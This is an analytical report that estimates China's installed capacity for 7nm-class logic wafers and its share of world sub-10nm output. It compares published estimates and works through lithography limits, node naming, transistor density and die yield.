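# China's share of advanced chip manufacturing capacity and its prospects below 10 nanometres by the mid-2030s

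## What has to be measured, and what would count as catching up

Logic chips do the computing in phones, servers and weapons, while memory chips store data. The Taiwanese company TSMC leads the world in making the most advanced logic chips. China makes a small share of them on older machines, because export controls deny it the newest, and estimates of that share vary widely. Judging these estimates, or forecasting the share for about 2035, requires first knowing what is being counted.

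The share matters because AI models train and run on advanced logic chips, so China's output of them limits the computing power it can build without imports. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, from the US forecasting group AI Futures Project, treats China's ability to make its own chipmaking machines as a central question in the US-China rivalry over AI. *Semiconductors*, an overview from MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, says the country also needs chips for modern weapons and for high-tech exports such as electric vehicles.

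### From wafer to chip

A chip is made on a small patch of a wafer, a polished disc of very pure silicon, usually 300 mm across. The factory, or fab, deposits a thin film on the wafer and coats it with a light-sensitive layer called resist. A lithography machine then shines ultraviolet light through a patterned plate to project a much smaller image of the pattern onto the resist. The fab develops the resist and etches the pattern into the film. It bombards parts of the silicon with ions to change how they conduct, then repeats the cycle for the next layer.

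A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, according to ASML's *How microchips are made*, and all of them must line up to within nanometres. The error in lining them up is called overlay. *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (Li, 2023) reports that the whole process involves thousands of steps and takes more than three months. At the end, a diamond saw cuts the wafer into separate chips, or dies. A wafer may hold thousands of small dies or only a few dozen large ones.

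Because of that spread, the industry rates a fab by wafers rather than chips. Capacity is the number of 300 mm wafers a fab can start each month (wpm). A fab may run below capacity, and some of the dies it makes will not work. The fraction that work is the yield.

Yield falls quickly as dies get bigger. Suppose half of all dies work at 140 mm², roughly the size of a recent Huawei phone processor. If defects land at random, a die four times as large works only when all four of its quarters do, which happens one time in sixteen. Designers offset some of this loss by adding spare circuits, but a process can still be good enough for phones and poor for large AI chips.

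### The companies

A foundry manufactures chips that other companies design. Its customers include "fabless" firms such as Nvidia, which design chips and own no fabs. An integrated maker does both jobs. Seven names recur:

- TSMC, of Taiwan, pioneered the pure foundry business in 1987 and is still the largest foundry.
- Samsung, of South Korea, is an integrated maker that also sells foundry services. It has a 2nm process, though Liang, in *Intel and Samsung advance 2nm GAA*, reports yields behind TSMC's.
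- Intel, of the United States, is an integrated maker whose process called 18A (18 ångströms, or 1.8 nm) competes at about the same level.
- SMIC, of Shanghai, is China's leading foundry and makes Huawei's most advanced chips.
- Hua Hong, also of Shanghai, is a foundry group known mainly for older chips. SMIC is licensing its advanced processes to Hua Hong and its affiliate Huali at the government's direction, according to Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, a laboratory teardown for the research firm SemiAnalysis.
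- Huawei designs phone and AI chips and, since the US sanctions of 2019, has become the central force in the state's drive for domestic ones.
- ASML, of the Netherlands, builds lithography machines and is the only commercial maker of the most advanced kind.

### Why lithography sets the limit

Of all the steps, lithography decides how small the features on a chip can be. ASML gives the governing formula, known as the Rayleigh criterion:

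smallest feature = k1 × wavelength ÷ NA

The numerical aperture, NA, measures how much light the optics can collect. The factor k1 covers everything else about the process and has a physical lower limit of 0.25. A chipmaker therefore needs better optics, a better-tuned process or light of a shorter wavelength to make finer features.

Immersion DUV (deep ultraviolet) machines project 193 nm light through a film of water. ASML's best DUV optics have an NA of 1.35, so the limit is 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 36 nm. EUV (extreme ultraviolet) machines use 13.5 nm light. The newest have an NA of only 0.55, but the shorter wavelength brings the limit down to about 6 nm.

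The 36 nm figure for DUV is the width of one line. Lines need gaps between them, so a single DUV exposure cannot repeat lines more often than about every 71 nm. The finest wiring that Ahmad and Wagner found in SMIC's newest production process repeats every 32.5 nm, less than half that distance. SMIC achieves this with multi-patterning, which builds one fine layer in several rounds, adding steps and time and lowering yield. It has no EUV machines because export controls have kept them all out of China.

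### "7nm" is a label

Chipmakers name each generation of process, or node, in nanometres. The number once matched a real dimension, such as the length of a transistor's gate, but it no longer does. WikiChip, a reference site on chip technology, describes recent names as marketing that differs from one foundry to the next. For example, Intel called one of its processes 10nm while maintaining that it roughly equalled TSMC's 7nm, and later renamed it "Intel 7", as EEJournal recounts.

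Engineers can measure pitch, the distance at which a structure repeats. The article *The Node Is Nonsense* singles out two pitches, from one gate to the next and from one wire to the next. Their product approximates the smallest area a transistor can occupy. In SMIC's newest process, N+3, the gates repeat every 57 nm and the finest wires every 32.5 nm.

Transistor density is the better measure because it also captures how tightly designers can pack whole circuits. Ahmad and Wagner compute it from the area of two standard circuits, weighting a simple logic gate at 60% and a storage element at 40%. N+3 has 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 107.7 million for TSMC's N6, a refinement of its 7nm node. By this measure, N+3 is close to TSMC's 7nm generation, which makes it a 7nm-class process regardless of SMIC's name for it.

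Sub-10nm capacity means capacity to make logic chips at nodes named 7nm or smaller. The cut-off is based on node names because published capacity data use them, but names can change when the technology does not. Intel's old 10nm lines began to count as sub-10nm when Intel renamed the process, although the machines were the same.

Other counts use different cutoffs, which makes a large difference. The OECD's *The chip landscape* defines "advanced logic" as everything under 20nm, which includes the much older 14nm and 16nm nodes. It also converts all wafers to 200 mm equivalents. A 300 mm wafer has 2.25 times the area of a 200 mm one, so the OECD's figure of 390,000 wafers a month for China equals about 173,000 wafers at 300 mm, including those from the 14nm lines. The OECD's 6nm to 22nm band isn't a useful substitute, since most of the capacity in it makes memory.

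### The gap today

TSMC began volume production at 7nm in the second quarter of 2018. It reached 2nm in the fourth quarter of 2025 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC officially begins 2nm chip volume production in Q4 2025*, 2025). SMIC is still in the 7nm class. *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* (Bùi, October 2026) reports that Huawei's latest flagship phone chip stacks a die made on SMIC's N+3 process on one made on the older N+2 process. Neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed the nodes.

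SMIC's lag behind TSMC depends on which milestone one picks. MERICS puts it at roughly five years, which fits the time from TSMC's 7nm in 2018 to the Huawei phone chip that SMIC made on N+2 in 2023. But SMIC was already shipping its first 7nm-class chips when SemiAnalysis reported on them in 2022, and counting to those gives about four years at most. SMIC's N+3 gives five years again, since it appeared in phones in late 2025 with the density of N6, which TSMC had scheduled for volume production by the end of 2020. TSMC also began making 5nm chips in 2020, and nothing SMIC is known to ship has matched those, so by that measure the lag is already about six years and still growing.

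Chips of equal density can also differ in speed and power use. Ahmad and Wagner compared the fastest core in Huawei's Kirin 9030, made on N+3, with a low-power core from Apple. Apple's core was 20% faster on integer work and drew 1 watt, while Huawei's drew 4.5 watts. Some of that difference comes from Huawei's core design and some from the process, but the comparison cannot separate the two.

### Four meanings of catching up

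People who say that China is catching up in chips may mean any of four things:

- (a) China makes a large volume of 7nm-class wafers.
- (b) China makes 5nm-class chips at commercial yield.
- (c) China makes the same output with Chinese tools only.
- (d) China matches the leading node of the day.

Only a count of wafers can settle (a), regardless of who built the machines or how old the process is. SMIC's licences to Hua Hong matter here because a second company running the same process adds wafers without advancing the technology.

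There are two requirements in (b), one of which is density. Ahmad and Wagner put TSMC's 5nm node at about 138 million transistors per square millimetre, and SMIC's N+3 is about 18% less dense. *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025), by the Canadian teardown firm TechInsights, found N+3 "significantly less scaled" than the 5nm nodes of TSMC and Samsung. A week later, the firm's *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro* (2025) described N+3's performance as approaching the 5nm class. Both may be right, because the first finding concerns dimensions and the second concerns performance, but only dimensions bear on which class the process belongs to.

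The other hurdle is yield. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) accepts that N+3 makes production-quality phone chips but expects low yields on the much larger chips that data centres use. A 5nm-class phone from Huawei would therefore be real progress but weak evidence about AI chips. Analysts disagree about whether SMIC can clear both hurdles without EUV. The OECD treats EUV as a requirement at 5nm, while Ahmad and Wagner outline a DUV route they consider plausible but slower and more expensive than SMIC's last step.

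The question in (c) is about the factory rather than the chip. SMIC began testing a Chinese-built immersion DUV machine in 2025, but MERICS cautions that years often separate such tests from volume production. ASML's EUV machines took a long time too, and by the AI Futures Project's account they could be called "pre-commercial" from 2006 until 2019. Claims about chips can also be mistaken for claims about tools, since a chip with no American parts can still have every layer made on imported machines. *Huawei says its new smartphone chip is entirely free of any US-made components* (Amir, 2026) reported one such claim about a chip in September 2026.

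The target in (d) moves as TSMC advances. Reaching TSMC's 2025 node in 2035 would be a great achievement for SMIC, but it would not be parity unless TSMC had made no progress in those ten years. Huawei's roadmap projects density equivalent to a 1.4nm node by 2031, but it reaches that figure, about 295 million transistors per square millimetre, by stacking layers of transistors and counting them all against one footprint. Ahmad and Wagner applied the same method to an AMD chip due in 2026 and got 460 million.

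Reaching one of the four would not mean reaching the others. China could reach (a) entirely with imported machines and make no progress on (c), or reach (c) at 7nm and be no closer to (d).

A headline from June 2026 shows how easily they can be confused. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* reported the teardown described above, and the headline is accurate: the pitch is 32.5 nm for N+3, against 36 nm in the 18A processors that Intel was shipping. SMIC had not overtaken Intel, which is (d), though someone who read only the headline might think so. That pitch belongs to a single layer of local wiring, and over whole circuits N+3 is 38% less dense than the densest version of 18A. The article's own answer to whether N+3 is as competitive as the leading nodes is "Not really". The claim also fails for (b), on the density figures already given, and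 for (c), because SMIC's advanced production still depends on imported lithography machines. The headline does support (a), in that SMIC has a working 7nm-class process and sells phone chips made on it, but it doesn't indicate how many wafers SMIC makes.

China's share of sub-10nm capacity measures only (a). A wafer from N+3 counts the same as one from TSMC's 2nm line in that share, but it should count for less in any estimate of computing power. On the densities above, a wafer of Intel's 18A can carry about 1.6 times as many transistors as a wafer of N+3, before any allowance for yield or for the electricity the finished chips consume. A 5% share of the wafers would therefore provide less than 5% of the computing power.

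## Counting the wafers China can make now

SMIC makes nearly all of China's sub-10nm wafers but does not publish how many, so every available figure is an outsider's estimate or a leak. Figures for 2025 range from about 10,000 to 60,000 wafers a month, partly because the sources count different things.

### The published estimates

The best-known low figure comes from Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output*. Two unnamed people told Nikkei that China wanted to raise its output of relatively advanced chips from "less than 20,000" wafers currently to 100,000 within one to two years. Nikkei counts 10nm as advanced, along with 7nm and below, so its definition is slightly wider than sub-10nm.

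It also gives no unit of time, and neither does TrendForce's 25 February summary, *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* and all-about-industries' *Chinese chip companies plan deep expansion of modern manufacturing technologies* both treat the figures as monthly. This is almost certainly right, because 20,000 wafers a year would be fewer than 1,700 a month, and Huawei's AI chips alone probably need more than that.

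The best-known high estimate is a few months older and comes from *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, another SemiAnalysis study (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025). It puts SMIC's capacity at 7nm and below at 45,000 wpm by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Patel and colleagues called these figures conservative, but all three were still forecasts in September 2025. The figures exclude the factories that Huawei was building for itself.

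A month later Morgan Stanley forecast about half that level, with 22,000 wpm at 7nm and below in 2025 and 42,000 in 2026, according to *Morgan Stanley upgrades SMIC on rising demand for China-made AI chips* (2025).

Goldman Sachs has the newest estimate, from August 2026, though readers have to work its 2025 figure back from a forecast for 2035. The bank expects China's supply of 7nm-and-below wafers to grow by 46% a year, and it puts the shortfall in 2025 at 92% of demand, as Caixin Global's *China's advanced chip supply to surge 46% annually through 2035, Goldman says* (2026) reports. The Korean news site fnnews (2026) gives the end point: 410,000 wafers a month in 2035, against demand of 619,000 that grows by 17% a year. That allows two calculations of supply in 2025:

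from supply: 410,000 ÷ 1.46^10 ≈ 9,300

from demand: 8% × 619,000 ÷ 1.17^10 ≈ 10,300

Goldman's starting point is therefore about 10,000 wpm, half of Nikkei's ceiling. Observatorio Global's *China's advanced chip supply to surge by 2035 despite equipment bottlenecks* reports that the forecast depends on yields as well as factories, so "supply" may well mean something narrower than capacity here. In the same model, SMIC adds 30,000 to 50,000 wpm of capacity every year from 2026 to 2031. Adding the first year's increase to 10,000 gives 40,000 to 60,000 wpm by the end of 2026, the same range that Morgan Stanley and SemiAnalysis reach.

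UBS's figures are harder to interpret. Tom's Hardware reports them as 30,000 to 50,000 wpm in 2025 and 50,000 to 60,000 in 2026, and applies them to everything from 28nm down. They may be yearly additions rather than totals, since UBS's phrase is "capacity expansion". Additions are more likely, because UBS also said that China was aiming for 150,000 to 160,000 wpm by the end of 2027, and a total of 60,000 in 2026 would leave 90,000 or more to add in a single year. That remark is quoted in Improve the News Foundation's *Will SMIC Begin Mass Production of 5nm or 5nm-Class Logic Chips*, a collection of quotations. The same collection includes a figure that deserves little weight, from the website FinancialContent, of 60,000 wpm at SMIC by late 2025, a third more than SemiAnalysis expected for that date.

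Companies other than SMIC have added little capacity so far. According to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*, the Hua Hong group can now make 7nm-class chips and may reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. In August, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) still described SMIC as China's only 7nm-class foundry. Among the Huawei-linked firms Nikkei Asia describes, PengXinWei runs a pilot line for research and development, and Dongguan Guangmao was still aiming to start.

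| Estimate | Published | Wafers a month | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 45,000 at end of 2025; 60,000 in 2026; 80,000 in 2027 | SMIC's capacity at 7nm and below |
| Morgan Stanley | October 2025 | 22,000 in 2025; 42,000 in 2026 | Capacity at 7nm and below |
| Unnamed sources in Nikkei Asia | February 2026 | Under 20,000 | China's output of "relatively advanced" chips |
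| UBS, in Tom's Hardware | February 2026 | 30,000–50,000 in 2025; 50,000–60,000 in 2026 | Perhaps yearly additions, 28nm and below |
| Goldman Sachs, in fnnews | August 2026 | About 10,000 in 2025 (worked back) | Domestic supply at 7nm and below |
| heise online | 2026 | Several thousand by end of 2026 | Hua Hong group's 7nm line only |

### Where the numbers come from

One way to estimate capacity is to count machines and cleanrooms. SemiAnalysis tracks equipment purchases and factory construction, and it estimates that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking tools in 2024. An analyst who knows how many machines a 7nm line needs can estimate wafer output from such purchases. But few of the machines are specific to one node. Patel and colleagues point out that ASML's NXT:1980, an immersion DUV model that China is allowed to buy, can make older chips as well as 7nm-class logic.

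Counting the machines Chinese firms have bought can also overstate their current capacity, because they order years' worth of equipment ahead of expected controls, and a line missing one kind of tool can't make anything. Zhao Haijun, SMIC's co-chief executive, warned in February 2026 that equipment SMIC had already bought might not form production lines that year, in a remark collected by Improve the News Foundation. Purchases through shell companies can have the opposite effect, because analysts leave out machines they don't know about.

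A second method works back from the number of chips sold. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend AI chips in 2026. About 1.07 million of these belong to the new 950 series, which relies mainly on SMIC. Each 950 has two logic dies of roughly 400 mm², so the series needs about 2.14 million working dies. A 300 mm wafer has room for about 140 dies of that size. If half of them work, the 950s need some 2,500 wafers a month. If the 50% yield instead applies to 140 mm² phone dies, only about 14% of the larger Ascend dies would work, and the 950s would need about 9,000 wafers a month.

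Phones probably take more wafers than Ascends. Making 10 million phone processors of 140 mm² in a year, at 50% yield, takes about 3,700 wafers a month. If Huawei needed 40 million a year (a number chosen only for illustration), phones and Ascends together would use between 17,000 and 24,000 wafers a month. That is around Nikkei's figure and would leave nothing for Cambricon, the AI chip designer that Nikkei places second to Huawei in access to domestic capacity.

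This method can fail when a company has stockpiled dies. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls. They also count 507,000 Ascends shipped in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, which together contain roughly two million dies. The TSMC stock could have supplied all of them, so Ascend sales in those two years are consistent with almost any level of production at SMIC, including none.

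A count of finished chips can also understate China's wafer production. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies mounted beside the processor, and China is short of it. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough processor dies in 2025 for a million of Huawei's 910C chips and almost half a million 910Bs, but expected many of those dies to remain unused until more memory was available.

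People inside the companies may know the true number, and they are the only source for Nikkei Asia's figure of "less than 20,000". But they may know only one site, or remember a figure from one meeting. According to Nikkei Asia, SMIC first made its 7nm-class chips in Shanghai and has been copying the process in Beijing, so a source at either plant could easily give a partial count. The figure is also an upper limit rather than an estimate, and readers can't check whether the two people who gave it meant wafers started, wafers finished or wafers' worth of working chips.

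### What SMIC's accounts allow

Company accounts are the only audited or regulated numbers, and they contain little direct information about 7nm. SMIC's *Announcement of 2026 Interim Results* (2026) lists seven current research projects, none identified as involving a process finer than 28nm. An executive told Nikkei that SMIC doesn't describe any of its facilities as advanced. The accounts do give an overall total, which sets an upper limit on the number of advanced wafers.

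SMIC states its capacity in 200 mm equivalents, so the total has to be divided by 2.25. AnySilicon's *SMIC Q2 2026 Revenue Surpasses $3 Billion* gives about 1.097 million a month for the second quarter of 2026:

1,097,000 ÷ 2.25 ≈ 488,000 wafers of 300 mm

Against that total, 20,000 advanced wafers would be 4% and 60,000 would be 12%.

This estimate assumes that SMIC makes all the advanced wafers and includes those lines in its published total. It also treats all of SMIC's capacity as 300 mm, though 300 mm wafers brought in only 78.2% of its wafer revenue that quarter. If capacity split the same way, SMIC would have about 381,000 wpm at 300 mm, and the advanced share would be 5% to 16%. A 7nm-class wafer also goes through many more steps than a 28nm one, so 12% of the wafers could occupy a much larger share of the machinery. None of this rules out either end of the range.

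SMIC's recent growth is a stricter test of the forecasts. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026) that monthly capacity rose from 1.078 million 200 mm-equivalent wafers in the first quarter to 1.1168 million in the third. That is an increase of about 17,000 wafers a month in 300 mm terms, across all nodes, or 34,000 over a full year at that pace. SemiAnalysis forecasts that SMIC will add 15,000 advanced wafers a month during 2026, and Morgan Stanley forecasts an increase of 20,000. Either would take up roughly half of SMIC's added capacity, which is possible for a company under orders to expand at 7nm. Goldman's forecast of 30,000 to 50,000 would take up nearly all of the added capacity or exceed it, unless SMIC is also converting older lines or leaves some advanced lines out of its published total.

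SMIC's revenue gives a rough ceiling on its sales of advanced wafers. 凤凰网's estimate of about $1,008 per 8-inch equivalent implies wafer revenue of about $3.06 billion in the third quarter. Phones accounted for 14.3% of that and computers and tablets for 18.3%, or about $1 billion together. If all of that $1 billion came from 7nm-class wafers, SMIC would have sold about 33,000 a month at $10,000 each, or 22,000 at $15,000. Both prices are assumptions, and the result would be too low if SMIC books AI processors under consumer electronics, its largest category. Still, an estimate of 60,000 advanced wafers a month would need an explanation of where SMIC records the revenue.

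### Installed, usable and allocated capacity

Installed capacity is the number of wafers a factory could start if every machine ran as planned. It can fall when a line moves to a process with more patterning rounds, because the same machines can then start fewer wafers. Usable capacity leaves out machines that are broken, held up by a missing companion machine, or not yet qualified for production. Allocated capacity is the part that one product or customer receives.

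Nikkei's figure of 20,000 and SemiAnalysis's 45,000 could both be right if Nikkei's sources were counting only wafers for AI chips. Patel and colleagues calculated that Ascend chips would need at most 20,000 of SMIC's monthly wafers. Zafar's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC's Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* describes a separate Morgan Stanley forecast that SMIC would make at most 18,000 AI-chip wafers a month by 2027. Both numbers are close to Nikkei's and cover only part of advanced production. But this reading is a little strained, because the Nikkei article also discusses Huawei's phone processors and refers to advanced output in general.

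The discrepancy more likely comes from the difference between installed and usable capacity. For both figures to be right, SMIC would have to get fewer than 20,000 wafers from machines rated at 45,000, or less than 45%. SMIC is running above 90% of capacity, so ordinary idle time can't explain that gap. Production lines that are still starting up could explain it, and so could poor yield if the sources counted only good chips and converted them to an equivalent number of wafers. One of Nikkei's sources called "the quality and quantity of the output" the key bottleneck.

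Different definitions can't fully explain the gap between Morgan Stanley's 22,000 and SemiAnalysis's 45,000, because Morgan Stanley's figure is also for capacity. If the bank's numbers are annual averages, capacity would have passed about 32,000 around the end of 2025, and timing would explain a little under half of the gap. The rest looks like disagreement about how many machines SMIC had working.

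### Signs of scarcity

SMIC is short of capacity. It used 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and 97.3% in the third. Average wafer prices rose by about 5.7% in the second quarter, according to AnySilicon, and SMIC says it negotiated increases for products in short supply. Zhao told reporters in November that the industry expects a severe crunch in 2027 that lasts until the middle or second half of 2028, according to *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) in the state-run Global Times.

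Most of this isn't evidence about 7nm. SMIC's management attributed the growth in shipments mainly to chips that surround AI processors, such as power controllers and interface chips. An analyst quoted in Global Times' *Chinese chip giant SMIC's Q2 net profit jumps nearly 262%* (2026) says that these chips mostly use nodes of 28nm and above. 付 and 王 (2026) of Everbright Securities add in *中芯国际(688981)2026年三季度业绩点评* that SMIC has been moving capacity freed by weak demand for phone and some consumer chips to specialty memory and power chips. The company-wide rate of 97.3% therefore doesn't show whether the 7nm lines are full or half-empty.

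There is less evidence specific to 7nm, but it also suggests that capacity is scarce. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, call that capacity a more immediate constraint on Chinese AI chips than design skill. Two people told Nikkei Asia that central and local governments help decide how much each designer gets. Officials would have little reason to do this if capacity were plentiful. Huawei receives the most, followed by Cambricon, Alibaba's chip unit T-Head and several smaller firms.

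Patel and colleagues appear to contradict this, since they argued that memory would replace SMIC as the bottleneck for Ascend by the end of 2025. But both claims can be true, because Huawei is first in line for wafers and may run out of memory before it runs out of dies, while designers further back lack wafers. Huawei has also found a partial way around the memory shortage. Epoch AI estimates that half of Huawei's 2026 output is a version of the 950 that probably uses a slower, more readily available kind of memory, which lets Huawei use more of SMIC's wafers.

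A queue doesn't show how much capacity SMIC has, because demand could exceed supply at 60,000 wafers a month as well as at 20,000. It is modest evidence against the highest figures, though, because if SMIC had 60,000 usable wafers a month and Huawei's newest AI chips took fewer than 10,000, plenty would be left for everyone else.

### A defensible range

For the end of 2026, a reasonable range for all of China is 25,000 to 65,000 wpm, with 45,000 as the best single figure.

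The low end is Nikkei's 20,000 plus about 5,000 for Hua Hong. It assumes that SMIC's advanced output has not grown since February, which is pessimistic because SMIC has been adding machines every quarter. The high end is SemiAnalysis's 60,000 for SMIC plus the same 5,000. A higher estimate would have to rely on UBS's ambiguous figures, government targets or Huawei's own factories. Huawei's factories are the most likely source of a surprise, since Patel and colleagues cite reporting that the factories' combined output could exceed SMIC's during 2026, but there is no sign yet that they are producing in volume.

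The central figure is based on Morgan Stanley's 42,000, again with an allowance for Hua Hong. It is consistent with SMIC's reported growth and doesn't assume that every machine is in use. The equivalent range for the end of 2025 is about 20,000 to 45,000, with a central figure near 30,000.

The bottom of these ranges is close to what Chinese factories were actually producing, and the top is the number of wafers their machines could start. A comparison with other countries should use installed capacity. If the figures for TSMC and Samsung are also installed capacity, that means using the centre of China's range or above. It is safer to base an estimate of how many chips China can make on the lower half.

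## Turning wafers into a share of world output

Calculating China's share requires a world total that counts the same thing as its 25,000 to 65,000 wafers a month. The best public total comes from SEMI (2025), a trade association for chipmakers and their suppliers. SEMI put world capacity at 7nm and below at 850,000 wafers a month in 2024 and 982,000 in 2025, and forecast 1.16 million for 2026 and 1.4 million for 2028.

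Interpolating between the 2024 and 2028 figures gives about 1.09 million for 2026, which is 6% below SEMI's own forecast for that year. With SEMI's figure, the central estimate for the end of 2026 is:

45,000 ÷ 1,160,000 ≈ 3.9%

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025, world 982,000 wpm | 2.0% (20,000) | 3.1% (30,000) | 4.6% (45,000) |
| End of 2026, world 1.16 million wpm | 2.2% (25,000) | 3.9% (45,000) | 5.6% (65,000) |
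| End of 2026, if the world total is 10% higher | 2.0% | 3.5% | 5.1% |

Nikkei's ceiling of 20,000 wafers would be 1.7% of the 2026 total, and SemiAnalysis's 60,000 would be 5.2%. The shares differ threefold because the estimates of China's wafers do. The world total is unlikely to be wrong by nearly as much.

SEMI's June 2025 forecast may be somewhat low, though, because chipmakers have since raised their spending. In April 2026, SEMI (2026) expected them to spend $133 billion on 300 mm fab equipment that year and $172 billion in 2029. By October, the forecasts had risen to $149 billion and $227 billion, according to Evertiq's *300mm fab equipment spending set to reach $227 billion by 2029* (2026).

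Little of the extra money can have added logic wafers in 2026, because fabs need time to install and qualify machines and much of the money goes to memory. The public summary of SEMI's *300mm Fab Outlook Report* (2026) gives no new total for 7nm and below, but it forecasts that overall 300 mm capacity will grow by 7% in 2026, the same rate as in the 2025 forecast, and by about 8% a year after that. The figure of 1.16 million for 2026 is therefore probably close, but the 1.4 million for 2028 looks more likely to be too low.

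SEMI's release also does not specify whether 1.16 million is a year-end figure or an average, or whether it includes the Intel lines that were renamed "7nm". It does not give the number of Chinese wafers in the total either, but this makes little difference to China's share. If SEMI had missed 40,000 of them, adding them back would lower the high estimate only from 5.6% to 5.4%.

SEMI tracks installed capacity, and by that measure China's share at the end of 2026 could be put at 4%, though the true figure could be further above that than below it. China's share of actual output may be lower, since TSMC's 5nm, 4nm and 3nm lines were fully booked in mid-2026 and some of SMIC's machines may not yet have been usable.

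China's share is rising because its capacity is growing faster than the world's. On the central estimates, China added 15,000 wpm during 2026 and the world added 178,000, so China, which started with 3% of world capacity, accounted for about 8% of the growth. To keep its share at 3.9% until 2028, China would need about 54,000 wpm of capacity.

A share of wafers doesn't account for transistor density, and the rest of the world is moving to denser nodes. SEMI expected capacity at 2nm and below to grow from under 200,000 wpm in 2025 to over 500,000 in 2028, more than a third of the advanced total. If every advanced wafer outside China were on N3P, a version of TSMC's 3nm process with about twice the transistor density of SMIC's N+3, China's 3.9% of the wafers would carry about 2% of the transistors. China's actual share of transistors in 2026 is between 2% and 3.9%, since many wafers outside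 China are still at 7nm and 5nm.

### Larger shares of other totals

Most of the far larger percentages cited for China trace back to Yole Group, a French market research firm. Tom's Hardware's *China could be the world's top semiconductor foundry hub by 2030* reports Yole's finding that China had 21% of world foundry capacity, just behind Taiwan's 23%, and its forecast that China would reach 30% by 2030. SemiMedia's *Mainland China set to lead global wafer foundry capacity by 2030* (2025) dates the 21% to 2024.

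Yole Group has since updated both numbers. Its *Status of the Semiconductor Foundry Industry 2026* (2026) puts China's share above 26% in 2025, and a companion release, *The global race for semiconductor manufacturing dominance*, projects about 30% by 2031. The jump from 21% to 26% in one year is suspicious. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese production grew by about 14% in 2025, which would have raised the share only to about 23% even if production elsewhere had not grown at all. Yole probably changed part of its count as well.

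Yole's total covers every kind of chip. Its definition of "foundry" includes memory makers such as Micron and SK Hynix, and firms such as Bosch that make chips for their own products. Yole forecasts 15.25 million wafers a month in 2031. Working back at 4% growth a year gives a world total of about 12 million in 2025, twelve times SEMI's figure for 7nm and below. China's 26% comes to roughly 3.1 million wafers a month, and 30,000 advanced wafers would be 1% of that. Yole's estimate of China's share is useful for questions about older chips, such as those in cars and appliances, but is almost no help with questions about AI processors.

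Share of revenue is the other common figure, and it is easier to misread because it happens to fall within the right range. SMIC took 5.4% of world foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Samsung had 5.9% and TSMC 72.5%. Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026) lists Hua Hong at 2.3% and Nexchip, another Chinese foundry, at 0.8%, which brings the total for Chinese firms in the top ten to 8.5%.

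These percentages cover all nodes and weight each wafer by its price. SMIC's revenue rose 20% in that one quarter, much faster than a foundry can add machines. TrendForce attributes the rise partly to early buying by makers of PCs and other consumer goods and to a memory shortage that raised demand and prices for flash, neither of which indicates more 7nm capacity.

The choice of denominator can more than double a manufacturer's share. Yole Group, for example, gives TSMC about 32% of all semiconductor manufacturing in 2025 and 68% of the open foundry market, which includes only fabs that make chips for outside customers.

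### From wafers to working dies

Getting from wafers to chips takes two steps: how many dies fit on a wafer, and how many of them work. For a wafer of diameter d and a die of area S, a standard approximation for the first is:

dies per wafer ≈ πd² ÷ 4S − πd ÷ √(2S)

The first term is the wafer's area divided by the die's area. The second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge, which waste more space when dies are large.

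For the second step, the simplest model assumes that fatal defects land at random. If a square centimetre has D0 of them on average, a die of area A has A × D0 on average, and the Poisson distribution gives the chance that it has none:

Y = exp(−A × D0)

Ahmad and Wagner measured Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor at about 140 mm². According to Epoch AI, the Ascend 910C, Huawei's most capable AI chip of 2025, has two logic dies of about 665 mm² each, and its successor, the 950, has 400 mm² dies. A 300 mm wafer has room for about 449 of the Kirin dies, 80 of the 910C dies or 143 of the 950 dies. The table gives the yield for each die at four defect densities, with the number of working dies per wafer in brackets.

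| Defects per cm² | Kirin 9030, 140 mm² | Ascend 950 die, 400 mm² | Ascend 910C die, 665 mm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 87% (390) | 67% (96) | 51% (41) |
| 0.2 | 76% (339) | 45% (64) | 26% (21) |
| 0.26 | 69% (312) | 35% (51) | 18% (14) |
| 0.5 | 50% (223) | 14% (19) | 4% (3) |

A 910C die has less than five times the area of a Kirin die, but at 0.2 defects per cm², a wafer produces one-sixteenth as many good 910C dies as good Kirin dies. A yield figure therefore means very little without the die size.

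The table also shows why Huawei would shrink its dies. At 0.2 defects per cm², going from 665 to 400 mm² triples the number of working dies per wafer and raises the total area of working silicon by about 80%. Epoch AI thinks yield was the likely reason for the change, since the 950 depends on SMIC much more than the 910C did. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) likewise describes smaller dies, joined by advanced packaging, as a route to reasonable yields and large volumes for Chinese AI chips. But the package is more complicated, and a fault in any added die or connection can ruin the whole chip.

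Yield lowers China's share only to the extent that SMIC's yield is worse than other makers'. Suppose SMIC has 0.2 defects per cm² and the other makers average 0.1, a number chosen for illustration. China's 3.9% of wafers would become 3.4% of working dies if every advanced fab in the world made dies the size of the Kirin's, and 2.0% if they all made dies the size of the 910C's.

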